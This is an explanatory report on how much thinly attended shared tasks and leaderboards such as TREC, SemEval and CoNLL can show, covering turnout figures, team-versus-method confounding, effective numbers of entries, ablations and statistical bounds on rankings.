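# What thinly attended shared tasks and leaderboards can establish about a research field

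## Shared tasks, leaderboards and how many teams enter them

In a shared task, organizers set one problem, supply the data and fix a scoring rule, and outside teams submit systems or outputs for scoring. The organizers then publish everyone's scores side by side. This lets researchers compare methods that they would otherwise test on different data with different measures. The format is common in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and in information retrieval, the study of search. A leaderboard similarly gives a public ranking of scores on a fixed test, and it usually stays open to new entries.

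Many shared tasks draw only a handful of teams, yet researchers cite the results as evidence that a method works or that a problem is still hard. Whether results from so few teams support a conclusion depends on how the organizers ran the task and what the conclusion is.

### From data release to overview paper

*SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the usual order of events in a shared task. Participants had to detect polarization, meaning sharp hostility between social or political groups, in online posts in 22 languages. The organizers gathered about 110,000 posts, had people label them, and split them into a training set for building systems, a small development set for trying them out, and a test set for the final scores. They released pilot data early, with a starter kit for beginners. In the development phase that followed, each participant could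 submit up to 999 times and watch an open leaderboard. For the evaluation phase, the organizers closed the leaderboard, allowed each participant five submissions and counted only the last.

The organizers scored systems by macro F1. F1 combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds, and the macro average gives every class equal weight, however rare. The organizers also scored a baseline, a reference system that shows what a simple or known method achieves. For this they used LaBSE, an existing multilingual language model, and trained it further on the task's data. Afterwards the teams wrote papers on their systems, and the organizers wrote the overview paper, which contains the results table and their interpretation of it.

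Scoring rules can be more idiosyncratic than F1. In *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), systems read a set of news reports and pick the direct causes of an event from four options, of which more than one may be right. An exact match scores one point, an answer with only some of the right causes and no wrong ones scores half a point, and an answer with any wrong cause scores zero. The organizers wanted to discourage over-prediction, and the rule does so, but the ranking then partly reflects how cautious each system is. Another reasonable rule might rank the same outputs differently.

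Shared tasks run on a fixed calendar. For another SemEval task of the same year, the *Call for Participation* from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) scheduled sample data for July 2025, training data for the end of September, evaluation for 12 to 30 January 2026, and papers for February. NIST's *Call to TREC 2024* set a similar timetable, with applications open until late May, results due in July or August for most tasks, scores returned around the end of September, and a conference in November.

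Retrieval tasks add a round of labeling after teams submit their results, because nobody can label millions of documents in advance. The organizers hand out the documents and a set of information needs, called topics. Each team returns a ranked list of documents for every topic, and hired assessors then read a selection of the returned documents and judge their relevance. The selection usually comes from the top of the submitted lists, a procedure known as pooling.

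In this report, a team is a group that submits to a shared task, and a run is one scored submission, so one team may have several runs in the table. Turnout is the number of teams that submit at least one scored run. Thin turnout means fewer than about ten independent teams, a threshold chosen for convenience because the field has no agreed cut-off.

A standing leaderboard differs from a shared task mainly in having no closing date. Anyone can submit at any time, and each newcomer can see the score to beat. Leaderboards often have no overview paper, so the record of an entry may be little more than a name and a number. Rows also accumulate as a leaderboard ages, so their number is a poor measure of how many groups were working on the problem at any one time. The polarization task ran like a leaderboard for some months, with 999 tries and visible scores, and then became a closed contest with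 five tries for the official result.

### Where the main series came from

The Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC, began in 1992 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. It was part of TIPSTER, a government text-processing project, but groups other than TIPSTER's contractors could also take part. Voorhees and Harman, in *The Text REtrieval Conferences (TRECs)*, list five aims, none of which is to name a winner: to encourage research on large test collections, to get industry, academia and government talking to one another, to move technology into products, to make better evaluation methods available, and to serve as a showcase for TREC's sponsor, the defence research agency DARPA.

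In 1994 TREC began dividing into tracks, each a shared task on its own problem. Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, call tracks incubators for new research areas and note that a track's first year often settles what the task is. By that standard, a track with four teams may have succeeded, even if its ranking is not very informative.

Senseval started in the summer of 1998 with the narrower aim of evaluating word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning of a word such as "bank" a given sentence uses. Kilgarriff and Palmer, introducing a journal issue on the exercise, describe it as the first open, community-based evaluation of programs for the task. It covered English, French and Italian, and 23 research groups took part. The next two workshops kept the name, and the series then became SemEval as its scope widened to meaning in general. By 2020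 it had reached its fourteenth edition, according to the *Proceedings of the fourteenth workshop on semantic evaluation*. On the series' website, SemEval's *International Workshop on Semantic Evaluation*, the organizers say its mission is to advance the state of the art in semantic analysis and to help create good annotated datasets.

CoNLL, the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning, has included a shared task in its yearly meeting since 1999. According to ODESIA's *CoNLL*, an entry on a portal of the Spanish university UNED, organizers provide training and test data so that systems can be compared systematically under the same conditions. The early tasks listed in CoNLL's *previous tasks* were small, well-defined pieces of language analysis. The first was bracketing noun phrases in 1999, followed by chunking (cutting a sentence into phrases), clause identification, and finding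 the names of people and places in 2002 and 2003.

### How many teams enter

TREC has the longest record. Soboroff and Awad print the number of groups in every track from 1992 to 2025, together with yearly totals. The total rose from 22 groups in 1992 to 117 in 2005 and fell to 56 by 2008. It peaked at 121 in 2011, the year a new track on searching microblog posts opened with 58, sank to 46 in 2023 and recovered to 73 in 2025. (Older sources differ a little. Voorhees and Harman put the first TREC at 25 systems.)

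The 73 groups in 2025 were spread over ten tracks, and a results table should be judged by the size of its track. The printed table of groups per track has some errors. The rows for the Million LLM track (on choosing which language model should answer a question) and for RAGTIME (on multilingual search and report writing) each begin with a stray 25. Soboroff and Awad's text gives those tracks six and twenty groups in 2025, and neither track appears in NIST's *The Thirty-Third Text REtrieval Conference (TREC 2024)*. The row for DRAGUN, a track on judging the trustworthiness of news, includes the five groups of 2024 but omits the ten of 2025.

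With those cells corrected, the table holds 241 track-years, counting one track in one year as one. They fall out like this:

| Groups in the track that year | Track-years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 38 | 16% |
| 6–9 | 51 | 21% |
| 10–14 | 60 | 25% |
| 15–19 | 36 | 15% |
| 20–29 | 40 | 17% |
| 30 or more | 16 | 7% |

Fewer than ten groups took part in 89 track-years, or 37 percent, and the median was twelve. The corrections barely change these figures, since the table as printed has 242 track-years and the same 89 and 38.

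Thin attendance predates TREC's later decline. Voorhees's *Overview of TREC 2004* includes the same table up to that year, and 29 of its 83 track-years (35 percent) had fewer than ten groups. From 2005 on, the figure is 60 of 158 (38 percent). The share varies much more between single years. In 2003 and 2004 every track had at least fourteen groups, while in 2025 six of the ten tracks had fewer than ten.

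Part of the explanation may be that each group enters fewer tracks. Voorhees observed that participants tended to submit to fewer tracks as the tasks became more different. Between 1996 and 2004 the number of groups nearly tripled, from 38 to 103, but track entries rose only from 81 to 140, so the average fell from just over two per group to about 1.4.

These counts probably overstate the number of independent teams. The list of organizations at TREC 2025 includes the organizers of the product search track and seven separate entries from one centre, the Human Language Technology Center of Excellence at Johns Hopkins University. For 2024, the table lists six groups for NeuCLIR, a track on searching across languages, but the *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) reports five participating teams, plus baselines from the coordinators, who are most likely the sixth group. That track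 produced 274 runs, so a long results table doesn't mean that many teams took part.

SemEval tasks look better attended on average. In *What is SemEval evaluating?*, Wysocki, Florea and Freitas (2020) counted 1,883 participating teams across 96 tasks from 2012 to 2019, or about 20 per task. A team that entered two tasks in a year counts twice. The yearly number of teams grew tenfold, from 62 to 646. But 542 of the 646 teams in 2019, or 84 percent, were in sentiment analysis, which means identifying whether a text is positive or negative, or which emotion it carries. The number of teams in all other tasks fell from 132 in 2017 to 115 in 2018 and 104 in 2019.

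Some SemEval tasks in those years drew very few teams. Three teams submitted results for answering mathematical questions, four for working out which character a mention in a dialogue refers to, and one for normalizing expressions of time. A 2017 task on turning English commands into program code also drew a single team. Wysocki and colleagues suspect that turnout varies because ready-made machine learning libraries suit standard classification better than unusual formats. Their figures are consistent with that. In 2018 and 2019, tasks whose output was something like a program, a timeline or an answer to a question averaged 7 teams, against 43.5 for tasks with simpler outputs such as class labels and scores. Low turnout on unusual tasks is a problem for anyone who relies on the results, because these tasks are also less likely to have other evidence to check the results against.

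Recent SemEval tasks mostly draw well over ten teams. In 2025, according to the abstracts in Rosenthal, Rosá and colleagues (2025), in *Proceedings of the 19th International Workshop on Semantic Evaluation (SemEval-2025)*, 43 teams entered the task on detecting false statements by language models, 31 entered the one on matching social media posts to fact-checked claims, and 66 entered the one on analysing narratives in the news. An abstract printed under the library-cataloguing task reports more than 200 teams, but it links to the emotion detection task's data and almost certainly belongs to that task. In 2026, the final results of the polarization task included 67 teams. A task that year on answering questions over several turns of conversation had 38 teams in its retrieval part, according to *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), and 26 in a part on generating answers, according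 to *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026).

The total number of teams in a shared task can be well above the number in any one ranking. The 2025 narrative task had 66 teams across three subtasks and five languages, and the team that came first in English narrative classification was one of 28 ranked there.

Early CoNLL tasks had just enough entries not to count as thinly attended. CoNLL's results page for the 2000 task lists eleven systems, and CoNLL's *Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (I)* lists twelve for 2002. Thin turnout also persists outside TREC. At *AlexandriaX 2026* (2026), a shared task on translating Arabic dialects, seven, four and six teams submitted to the three subtasks.

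AlexandriaX had 38, 33 and 35 registrations for those subtasks, so between about one in eight and one in five of the registered teams submitted anything. Of the 310 teams that registered for the 2025 narrative task, 66 submitted entries. *StanceEval 2026* (2026), on detecting whether a text is for or against something, received 80 registrations and entries from 30 teams. After the organizers excluded unregistered entrants, hand-labelled test answers and repeated attempts to guess the hidden labels, 21 teams remained in one ranking and 13 in the other.

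Other organizers filter teams themselves at this last stage. Naseem and colleagues printed results only for teams that also wrote a system paper, which reduced the main polarization subtask from 79 teams to 56. An overview paper may put any of these numbers in its abstract. Cao and colleagues introduce their task by saying it "attracted 122 participants", which is a different measure from the 21 teams that wrote papers for it.

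### What people conclude from a results table

The most modest conclusion a shared task can support is that something can be done. In a 2025 SemEval task on idioms, the best methods reached human-level performance at matching images to idiomatic phrases, according to the organizers. One valid run is enough to establish such a claim, however many teams entered, provided the test measures what it is supposed to and the run followed the rules.

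Most readers first look for which system is better. In the 2026 conversation task, RaguTeam scored 0.7827 and the best baseline scored 0.6390. This comparison involves only two systems on one test, so the other 25 teams don't affect it, though they do affect what RaguTeam's first place means.

Researchers usually care more about methods than about particular systems, so they go on to claim that one method works better than its rivals. In the CoNLL task of 2000, all eleven systems beat the baseline. Six had F-scores between 91.5 and 92.5, and two did much better. One of those two, built by Kudoh and Matsumoto, used support vector machines, a technique for drawing a boundary between classes of examples. Its score reflects everything they put into the system, so it doesn't by itself show that support vector machines suit the problem. Wysocki and colleagues similarly warn that the best system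 at SemEval depends on the team's expertise, its features and its language resources as well as on the core algorithm.

The broadest claims drawn from shared tasks are about the state of a field. Voorhees and Harman wrote that retrieval effectiveness had roughly doubled in TREC's first seven years. Their evidence came from a single system, Cornell University's SMART, but Cornell had run each year's version on every year's test questions, so changes in question difficulty could not explain the trend. They extended the result to the whole field because other systems performed comparably. Naseem and colleagues make a similarly broad claim from much less evidence. One team in the polarization task concentrated on four South Asian languages and consistently ranked below tenth. From this they conclude that cultural variation "is still a major challenge in NLP research", although that claim also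 covers researchers who never entered the task.

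## Separating a method's effect from its team's

A shared task gives every team the same test and scoring rule, but its organizers have little control over differences in the teams' experience, computing power, outside data and hours of work. The entries are therefore only partly comparable, yet people often treat them as comparable when they infer from a results table that the top-ranked method works best.

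The argument that method M works best because it came top can go wrong at each step. M may have come top only because of the particular questions in the test, and another system might come first on a new set. It may also be unclear what M is, since many winning systems combine several methods. The entries are comparable only if the teams would have done about equally well with the same method, and a results table contains no evidence of that when each team used a different one. Finally, M has beaten only the rivals that entered, in the versions those teams built, so "works best" is a much broader claim than the results support.

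### One team per method

It helps to write a score as a sum:

score = task average + method effect + team effect + chance

Suppose team A uses method M and scores 80, while team B uses a rival method and scores 75. M could be five points better than its rival and the teams equally good, or M could be three points worse and team A eight points better. Both explanations fit the scores exactly. Statisticians call method and team confounded when they vary together like this, because nobody can tell their effects apart.

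Adding test questions shrinks the part of the score difference due to chance, so the organizers can become very sure that A's system beats B's, but it doesn't help separate the method's effect from the team's. Better evidence comes from one team running both methods, because the team effect then cancels out. It can also come from several independent teams using each method, so that strong and weak teams roughly balance, although they won't if the stronger teams all prefer the same method.

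The team effect has several sources. Some teams are more skilled at tuning a system and noticing when something has gone wrong. A team with more computing power can train a larger model, or try hundreds of settings and submit the best. Some teams have useful data that others lack. Two teams that implement the same published formula can also get different results because their software splits text into words differently or has different default settings.

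### Counting related runs

Several runs from one team are not several independent pieces of evidence. They usually share code, data and people, so if one does well the others probably will too. The effective number of entries is the number of independent entries that would carry as much information as the related runs in the table. For N runs, with m runs per team, it is

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

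where r is the correlation between the scores of two runs from the same team. It is 0 if one run's score gives no hint about the other's, and 1 if a team's runs always score alike.

The formula comes from comparing the variances of two averages. If scores have variance σ², the average of N independent runs has variance σ²/N. When each run has correlation r with each of the m − 1 others from its team, the variance grows to σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/N. An average over n independent entries would have variance σ²/n, and setting the two equal gives n = N/(1 + (m − 1)r). The effective number n is N when r = 0 and falls to N/m, the number of teams, when r = 1. Survey statisticians make the same correction when a sample includes several people from each household.

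The result applies to questions about entries in general, such as how well systems handle a task. It doesn't apply to comparisons within a team, where the correlation helps because comparing the runs cancels much of what they share. It also assumes that teams are independent of one another and submit equal numbers of runs, and neither is quite true in practice.

### Tip-of-the-tongue search at TREC 2025

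*Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a task where separating a method's effect from its team's matters. Someone half remembers a film, a celebrity or a type of cheese and describes it at length without being able to name it. The system must find the matching page among 6.4 million Wikipedia articles.

The test had 622 such descriptions. A website where people ask for help identifying films supplied 172, NIST's assessors wrote 150 after recognizing a picture but failing to recall the name, and language models wrote the other 300. Each description has one correct page. Under the official measure, NDCG@1000, a system scores 1 for placing that page first, 0.5 for placing it third, and less the further down it appears, with 0 if it isn't among the first thousand.

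Eight outside groups submitted 29 runs, which is thin turnout by this report's threshold. The overview's totals of nine groups and 32 runs include the organizers and their three baselines.

| Group | Runs | Best score | Worst score | Training data | Runs that used the organizers' baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRCB | 4 | 0.682 | 0.646 | Provided and other | 0 |
| DS@GT | 7 | 0.411 | 0.145 | Provided only, except in one run | 4 |
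| webis | 2 | 0.369 | 0.262 | Other only | 2 |
| ufmg | 4 | 0.277 | 0.164 | Provided only | 0 |
| dgthesis | 1 | 0.207 | 0.207 | Provided and other | 1 |
| uva illc | 6 | 0.176 | 0.000 | Other only | 0 |
| DUTH_XANTHI | 3 | 0.154 | 0.140 | Provided only | 0 |
| mst | 2 | 0.083 | 0.001 | Provided only | 0 |
| Organizers | 3 | 0.170 | 0.051 | Provided only | – |

The outside groups submitted 3.6 runs each on average. With r = 0.8, the effective number of entries is 29 / (1 + 2.6 × 0.8), or about 9.

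The value of 0.8 for r is close to the estimate from the scores, which is about 0.87 because 89 percent of the variation among outside runs is between groups. Much of that variation comes from SRCB, whose four runs score close together and far above everyone else's. Without SRCB the estimate drops to 0.46, which would put the effective number for 29 runs at about 13. But the groups are also very unequal in size, and allowing for that at r = 0.8 lowers the effective number to about 7. The exact number is therefore uncertain, but all of these estimates of it are much closer to the eight groups than to the 29 runs.

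Counting runs as if they were independent can make a weak pattern look overwhelming. Six outside runs combined the provided training data with other data, and four of them took the top four places. If 29 independent runs had finished in random order, the chance that all of the top four came from those six would be 1 in 1,583. But SRCB submitted all four runs. Two of the eight groups, SRCB and dgthesis, used both kinds of data in every run, so if the groups had finished in random order, the chance that one of these two came first would be 1 in 4.

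The averages are misleading in the same way. Runs that combined provided and other data averaged 0.50, while outside runs that used only the provided data averaged 0.21. Without SRCB, the two remaining combined runs average 0.18. The other data may well have made SRCB's system so good, but a better model or better engineering could equally explain it, and we can't tell which from the table.

SRCB had a large lead, 0.68 to 0.41, and was already well ahead at finding candidate pages, even before ranking them. Its three best runs had the right page in their first thousand results for 91 percent of descriptions, while no other group got above 76 percent. The three runs found exactly the same share of the answers, which suggests that they reordered the same candidates, and their scores differ by only about 0.01. Since no SRCB run left out whatever made the search so effective, comparing its runs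 doesn't identify the cause.

A comparison within DS@GT is more revealing. Two of its runs also found the same share of the answers, 61 percent, so they probably ranked the same pages, but one scored 0.334 and the other 0.145. Since both runs came from one team, the gap must come from something DS@GT changed between them, most likely how it ordered the candidates. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ordering, because the weaker run also used different training data.

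The organizers' own entries are the clearest evidence of how much implementation matters. They submitted two versions of BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. The version built with the Anserini toolkit scored 0.103, and the one built with PyTerrier scored 0.170. Of the 29 outside runs, 26 beat the Anserini version and 15 beat the PyTerrier one. The choice of toolkit therefore greatly changes the answer to whether newer methods improve on BM25.

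Some runs add almost no information. The bm25_negations run from uva illc matches the PyTerrier baseline to four decimal places on all four measures, so whatever the group changed seems to have had no effect. Two of the group's other runs match each other just as closely. Another, bm25_hedges_neg, scored zero on every measure. It didn't return a correct page in the first thousand results for any of the 622 descriptions, although ordinary BM25 does for almost half of them. The cause is far more likely to be a fault in the program or the submitted file than a bad idea, so the zero shouldn't count against the method.

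The teams weren't fully independent of one another either. Three groups used the organizers' baselines in seven runs, as lists of candidates to reorder or as a source of wrong answers for training. The single run from dgthesis has exactly the same recall as the PyTerrier baseline, as one would expect if it only reordered the baseline's results. Most groups also couldn't rule out that their models had been trained on the test data. When Arguello and colleagues asked participants whether they were certain this hadn't happened, only two groups said yes for all their runs. Developers of large language models seldom disclose their training data in enough detail for anyone to be sure.

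### When several teams use the same method

If independent teams use method M and all do well, it is less plausible that M did well only because strong teams happened to choose it. How much less plausible depends on the number of entries.

If two of four entries use method M and the method makes no difference, those two are equally likely to finish in any of the six possible pairs of places. M's best possible result, first and second, therefore happens by chance one time in six. A bigger test set or a wider winning margin can't lower this probability. A test that assumed team scores follow a bell curve could produce a smaller one, but four teams are too few to check that assumption.

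The same calculation gives the chance that the M entries take all the top places by luck in larger tasks:

| Entries | One uses M | Two use M | Three use M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 4 |
| 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 20 |
| 8 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 56 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 45 | 1 in 120 |
| 16 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 560 |

Researchers often take a result seriously if it had at most a 1 in 20 probability of arising by chance. If only one team uses M, M must rank first among at least twenty entries to meet that threshold. Small tasks such as BlackboxNLP 2025, on interpreting language models, face the same limit. These are best cases because they assume that every entry comes from a separate team and that someone chose M to test before seeing the results.

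### Maximum entropy at CoNLL-2003

The 2003 CoNLL task had enough entries to make such a calculation worthwhile. Systems had to find the names of people, organizations, places and other things in English and German newspaper text. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) lists sixteen systems, scored by F1.

Five of the systems used maximum entropy models, alone or with other techniques. These models weigh clues such as capital letters and neighbouring words to estimate the probability that a word belongs to each class. They fit the training data while otherwise keeping the probabilities as even as possible. The five included the top three systems in English and the top two in German, and the organizers concluded that these models "seem to be a good choice for this kind of task".

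There are 560 ways to pick three systems out of sixteen, and in ten of them all three come from the five maximum entropy systems. If the technique made no difference, the chance of the top three all using it would be 10 in 560, or about 1.8 percent. The fact that they all did is reasonable evidence of a link between the technique and a high rank.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The organizers noticed it after the event, and with around a dozen techniques in the field, at least one was quite likely to look good by chance. The number of top places to count is also arbitrary. The five systems came 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 6th and 10th in English, and a random ordering would give them ranks adding up to 22 or less about 1 percent of the time. In German they came 1st, 2nd, 6th, 7th and 12th, and the chance of a total that low is nearly 6 percent. The German result isn't independent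 confirmation either, since the same teams built the same kinds of system for both languages.

It is also unclear which systems count as maximum entropy. McCallum and Li entered a conditional random field, which extends the maximum entropy idea from single words to whole sentences, and came ninth in English. Counting theirs as a sixth maximum entropy system would double the chance figure to 3.6 percent.

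Three teams used maximum entropy models and no other learning technique, so their results give some idea of how much everything else mattered:

| Team | English F1 | English rank | German F1 | German rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chieu and Ng | 88.31 | 2 | 65.67 | 12 |
| Curran and Clark | 84.89 | 6 | 68.41 | 7 |
| Bender, Och and Ney | 83.92 | 10 | 68.88 | 6 |

The English scores of the three teams that used the same learning technique span more than four points, and their order is reversed in German. The learning technique alone therefore doesn't explain why Chieu and Ng came second overall in English. They were the only team to use information from the rest of the document. Based on the previous year's task, the organizers remarked that the choice of such features matters at least as much as the choice of learning technique.

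The winning score, by Florian, Ittycheriah, Jing and Zhang, is even harder to credit to one method. Their system combined a maximum entropy model with three other classifiers, and used gazetteers (lists of known names) and the output of two name recognizers trained on other data. No other team had such recognizers. The system's lead over Chieu and Ng in English, 88.76 to 88.31, wasn't significant when the organizers recalculated the scores on 250 random samples of sentences.

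In *Named Entity Recognition through Classifier Combination* (2003), Florian, Ittycheriah and colleagues reported an F-score of 91.6 on the English development data without outside resources. Adding gazetteers and outside recognizers cut the remaining error by 15 to 21 percent (the task overview gives 27). If the benefit was similar on the test set, their winning system would have scored about 85 to 87 without these resources. The same rough calculation for Chieu and Ng's second-place system gives about 86. Klein and colleagues, who came third without using any outside information, scored 86.07. The gap between third place and the top two may therefore be due entirely to outside resources.

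Even comparing two systems from the same group doesn't always isolate a method's effect. Carreras, Màrquez and Padró entered twice, once with voted perceptrons and once with AdaBoost. The perceptron system did better in both languages, by 0.7 points in English and 2.7 in German, but it also used gazetteers and the AdaBoost system didn't. Because this group entered twice, the sixteen systems came from at most fifteen independent teams.

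Small corrections could also change the ranking. According to CLiPS's *Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (II)*, the task's website, one team corrected its English score from 81.70 to 82.69 after the deadline, enough to move it up a place. The correction is more than twice the gap between first and second place.

#### What happened to the method and the data

Researchers kept using the dataset long after the competition ended. ACL's *CONLL-2003 (State of the art)*, a page that tracks results on it, cites work from 2015 and 2018. In the 2015 paper, Huang, Xu and Yu combined a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of neural network that reads text in sequence, with a conditional random field.

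Both techniques had been used in the 2003 competition. Hammerton's LSTM came last in both languages, and its English score of 60.15 was barely above the baseline's 59.61. McCallum and Li's conditional random field was in the middle of the table. Nobody could have predicted from the 2003 ranking that researchers would later build strong systems with both. Maximum entropy survived in a sense, as part of the conditional random field, but the lesson that it was the technique to choose for finding names didn't last.

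#### Combining the entries

Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder also combined systems by majority vote, which requires several different entries. They found the set whose vote did best on the development data, then applied that vote to the test set. In English, a set of five systems scored 90.30, with 14 percent less error than the winner. In German, a different set of five scored 74.17, against the winner's 72.41.

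The five English systems in the vote included Whitelaw and Patrick's, which ranked 13th but worked with characters while the others worked with words. The German five left out the top two German systems. McCallum and Li's entry was the only one in both sets. A weak system can improve a vote if it makes different mistakes from the rest, so the low-ranked entries contained information that the ranking doesn't show and were much more useful than four nearly identical runs from one team would have been.

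### Analysis of variance

An obvious response is to apply better statistics to TREC's existing results. In *A Statistical Analysis of the TREC-3 Data*, Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein did this for 42 runs on 50 queries using analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its possible sources. For the main search task, differences between queries accounted for 55 percent of the variation and differences between runs for only 18 percent, with the remaining 26 percent attributed to neither.

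They then checked which runs differed reliably from one another. With 42 runs there are 861 pairs, and testing each one separately would almost certainly produce some false differences. They used the Scheffé test, which guards against this by requiring a larger gap. The best run averaged 0.423 and the 20th averaged 0.269, a difference of 0.154, which is just short of the 0.158 required. So the test didn't show that the winner was reliably better than any of the next 19 runs. A less strict test would separate more of the runs.

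Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein concluded that different approaches suit different queries. The large differences between queries don't establish this, because some queries may just have been hard for every run. The leftover 26 percent is better evidence, because it includes cases where a run did unusually well or badly on a particular query. But with only one score per run and query, the analysis can't separate those cases from noise.

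A more basic limitation is that the analysis treats each run as a single unit, combining team, method, data and software, so it shows how much the runs differed but not why. Banks, Over and Zhang (1999), in *Blind Men and Elephants*, reviewed analysis of variance and five other ways of studying TREC results, and reported that none had produced substantial new insights. Part of the reason may be that the entries don't include the comparisons needed. Later analysis can't supply the missing scores if no team ran both methods.

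### Running the missing combinations

Ferro and Silvello (2016) argue in *A General Linear Mixed Models Approach to Study System Component Effects* that the systems entered in TREC are not a systematic sample of the possible combinations of components, and that their builders often describe them too loosely for anyone to know which components they used. To solve this, Ferro and Silvello built every combination themselves.

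In *Towards an Anatomy of IR System Component Performances*, Ferro and Silvello (2017) varied three parts of a search engine: the stop list, which removes common words such as "the"; the stemmer, which reduces related forms such as "searching" and "searched" to a common stem; and the retrieval model, the formula that scores each document. They combined six stop-list settings, six stemmer settings and 17 models into 612 systems and ran them on 100 TREC news topics. They built every system with the same software, Terrier, and left the models at their default settings, so neither team nor toolkit could explain any of the differences between systems.

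They measured each component's influence with a statistic called omega squared, which counts as small from 0.01 to 0.06, medium up to 0.14 and large above that. The choice of retrieval model, the component researchers usually argue about, scored 0.047. Stop lists scored 0.068 and stemmers 0.027. The interaction between stop list and model, which is how much the effect of one depends on the choice of the other, scored highest at 0.117. On a second collection, of web pages, models mattered more than stop lists, but the interaction was again the largest effect.

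BM25 and a rival model known as DirichletLM illustrate the interaction. These are their average precision scores, with and without preparation of the text:

| Model | With stop list and stemmer | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.238 | 0.158 |
| DirichletLM | 0.197 | 0.191 |

BM25 beats DirichletLM if both systems use a stop list and stemmer, and loses if neither does. In a shared task with one team per model, DirichletLM would win by 0.197 to 0.158 if only its team used these tools, and BM25 would win by 0.238 to 0.191 if only its team did. A reader of either results table would probably attribute the win to the model rather than the text preparation.

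The example also shows that the sum at the start of this section was too simple, because it treated a method's effect as one fixed amount. Here BM25 ranges from 0.03 worse to 0.04 better than its rival, depending on two details that a team might not mention. Which model is best therefore depends on the rest of the system.

Grids like this are practical when components take little compute to run. Ayter, Chifu and colleagues tested more than 80,000 search engine configurations on 100 queries, but training 612 large language models would be far less practical. Ferro and Silvello's grid also leaves out a team's skill at tuning its system, and a method that does poorly with default settings might do much better when experts tune it.

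### Removing one part at a time

An ablation takes less work. A team removes or replaces one part of its system and runs the test again. Florian and colleagues did this when they compared results with and without their additional resources. Everything else stays the same, so the team effect largely cancels out. But the result applies only to that system. For example, removing the stop list and stemmer lowers BM25's score by a third but barely changes DirichletLM's.

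An ablation is much more persuasive when several teams run it. At CoNLL-2003, eleven teams used information beyond the supplied training data, mostly gazetteers, and nine of them reported how much it reduced their English error on the development data. The reductions were 27, 22, 19, 17, 12, 8, 7, 3 and 1 percent. If outside information were as likely to hurt as to help, all nine teams would see a reduction only about one time in 500.

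The true odds are less impressive, because a team that found no benefit would probably have dropped the extra information and reported nothing. Still, these nine teams used different learning techniques and features, and each compared its own system with and without the extra information. Their results support "outside name lists help in English" much better than the competition's ranking supports "maximum entropy works best".

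Such tests are still needed when turnout is high. ARC Prize 2026, a contest on abstract reasoning puzzles, drew 8,466 teams across its two main competitions (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, which used an open language model, compressed to fit on limited hardware, and ran several agents that wrote and tested programs. For the interactive puzzles, the agents also kept notes in files. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. A high rank among thousands of competitors is strong evidence that the whole system is good, but finding out which choices mattered still requires changing them one at a time.

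### The same model under two test setups

Sometimes scores differ because of the software that connects a system to the test. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles are small interactive games whose rules and goals a player has to work out. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on them in November 2026 with one setup and 70.3 percent with another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups in its results for an earlier version of the model. The standard setup is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called a provider adapter, keeps the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores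 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect from the same two features for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Because the model stays the same, these comparisons isolate the setup's effect about as well as an ablation would. They also show that the measured effect of extra reasoning depends on the setup. Under the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on how much reasoning effort the testers selected, but with the adapter it stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 percent.

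ARC Prize treats the two setups as answering separate questions. The standard setup tests how models compare through an identical, minimal interface, and the other tests how well each model performs with the tools its maker designed for it. ARC Prize publishes both scores with labels. The distinction affects rankings. Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard setup with 81.2 percent, against 70.3 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing Fable's 81.2 with the 100 that Astra scored using its maker's tools would reverse the order, but it would compare the setups as much as the models.

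## What top scores, rankings and failures mean when few compete

A system's score may show that a task is possible, or that one system is better than another, even if nobody can tell which part of the system made it win. Low turnout barely affects some of these conclusions but invalidates others.

### One success and several failures

One valid success proves that a thing can be done, however many other teams failed or stayed away. The result must be too good to be luck, but low turnout helps rule luck out. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) describes a hypothetical competition to predict 20 flips of a fair coin. A single entrant has a 0.02 percent chance of getting at least 18 right. With 1,000 independent entrants, the chance that somebody does so is 18 percent, and the organizers might think that someone had learned to predict coin flips. With four entrants,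 the chance is only 0.08 percent, so a striking success among four entries is harder to dismiss as a fluke than the same success among a thousand.

Failures are much harder to interpret. Suppose that a share p of teams like the ones that entered could solve the task. The chance that n independent teams all fail is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures:

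upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If four teams attempt a task and all fail, as many as 53 percent of comparable teams might still be able to solve it, because at that rate four failures out of four would happen one time in twenty. This upper bound falls to 26 percent if ten teams all fail and 10 percent if thirty do, and it takes 59 failures with no successes to get it below 5 percent.

These figures assume independent teams, so when teams submit several runs each, n should be the effective number of entries. They also assume the teams are a random sample of those that might have entered, which is doubtful because teams choose whether to enter.

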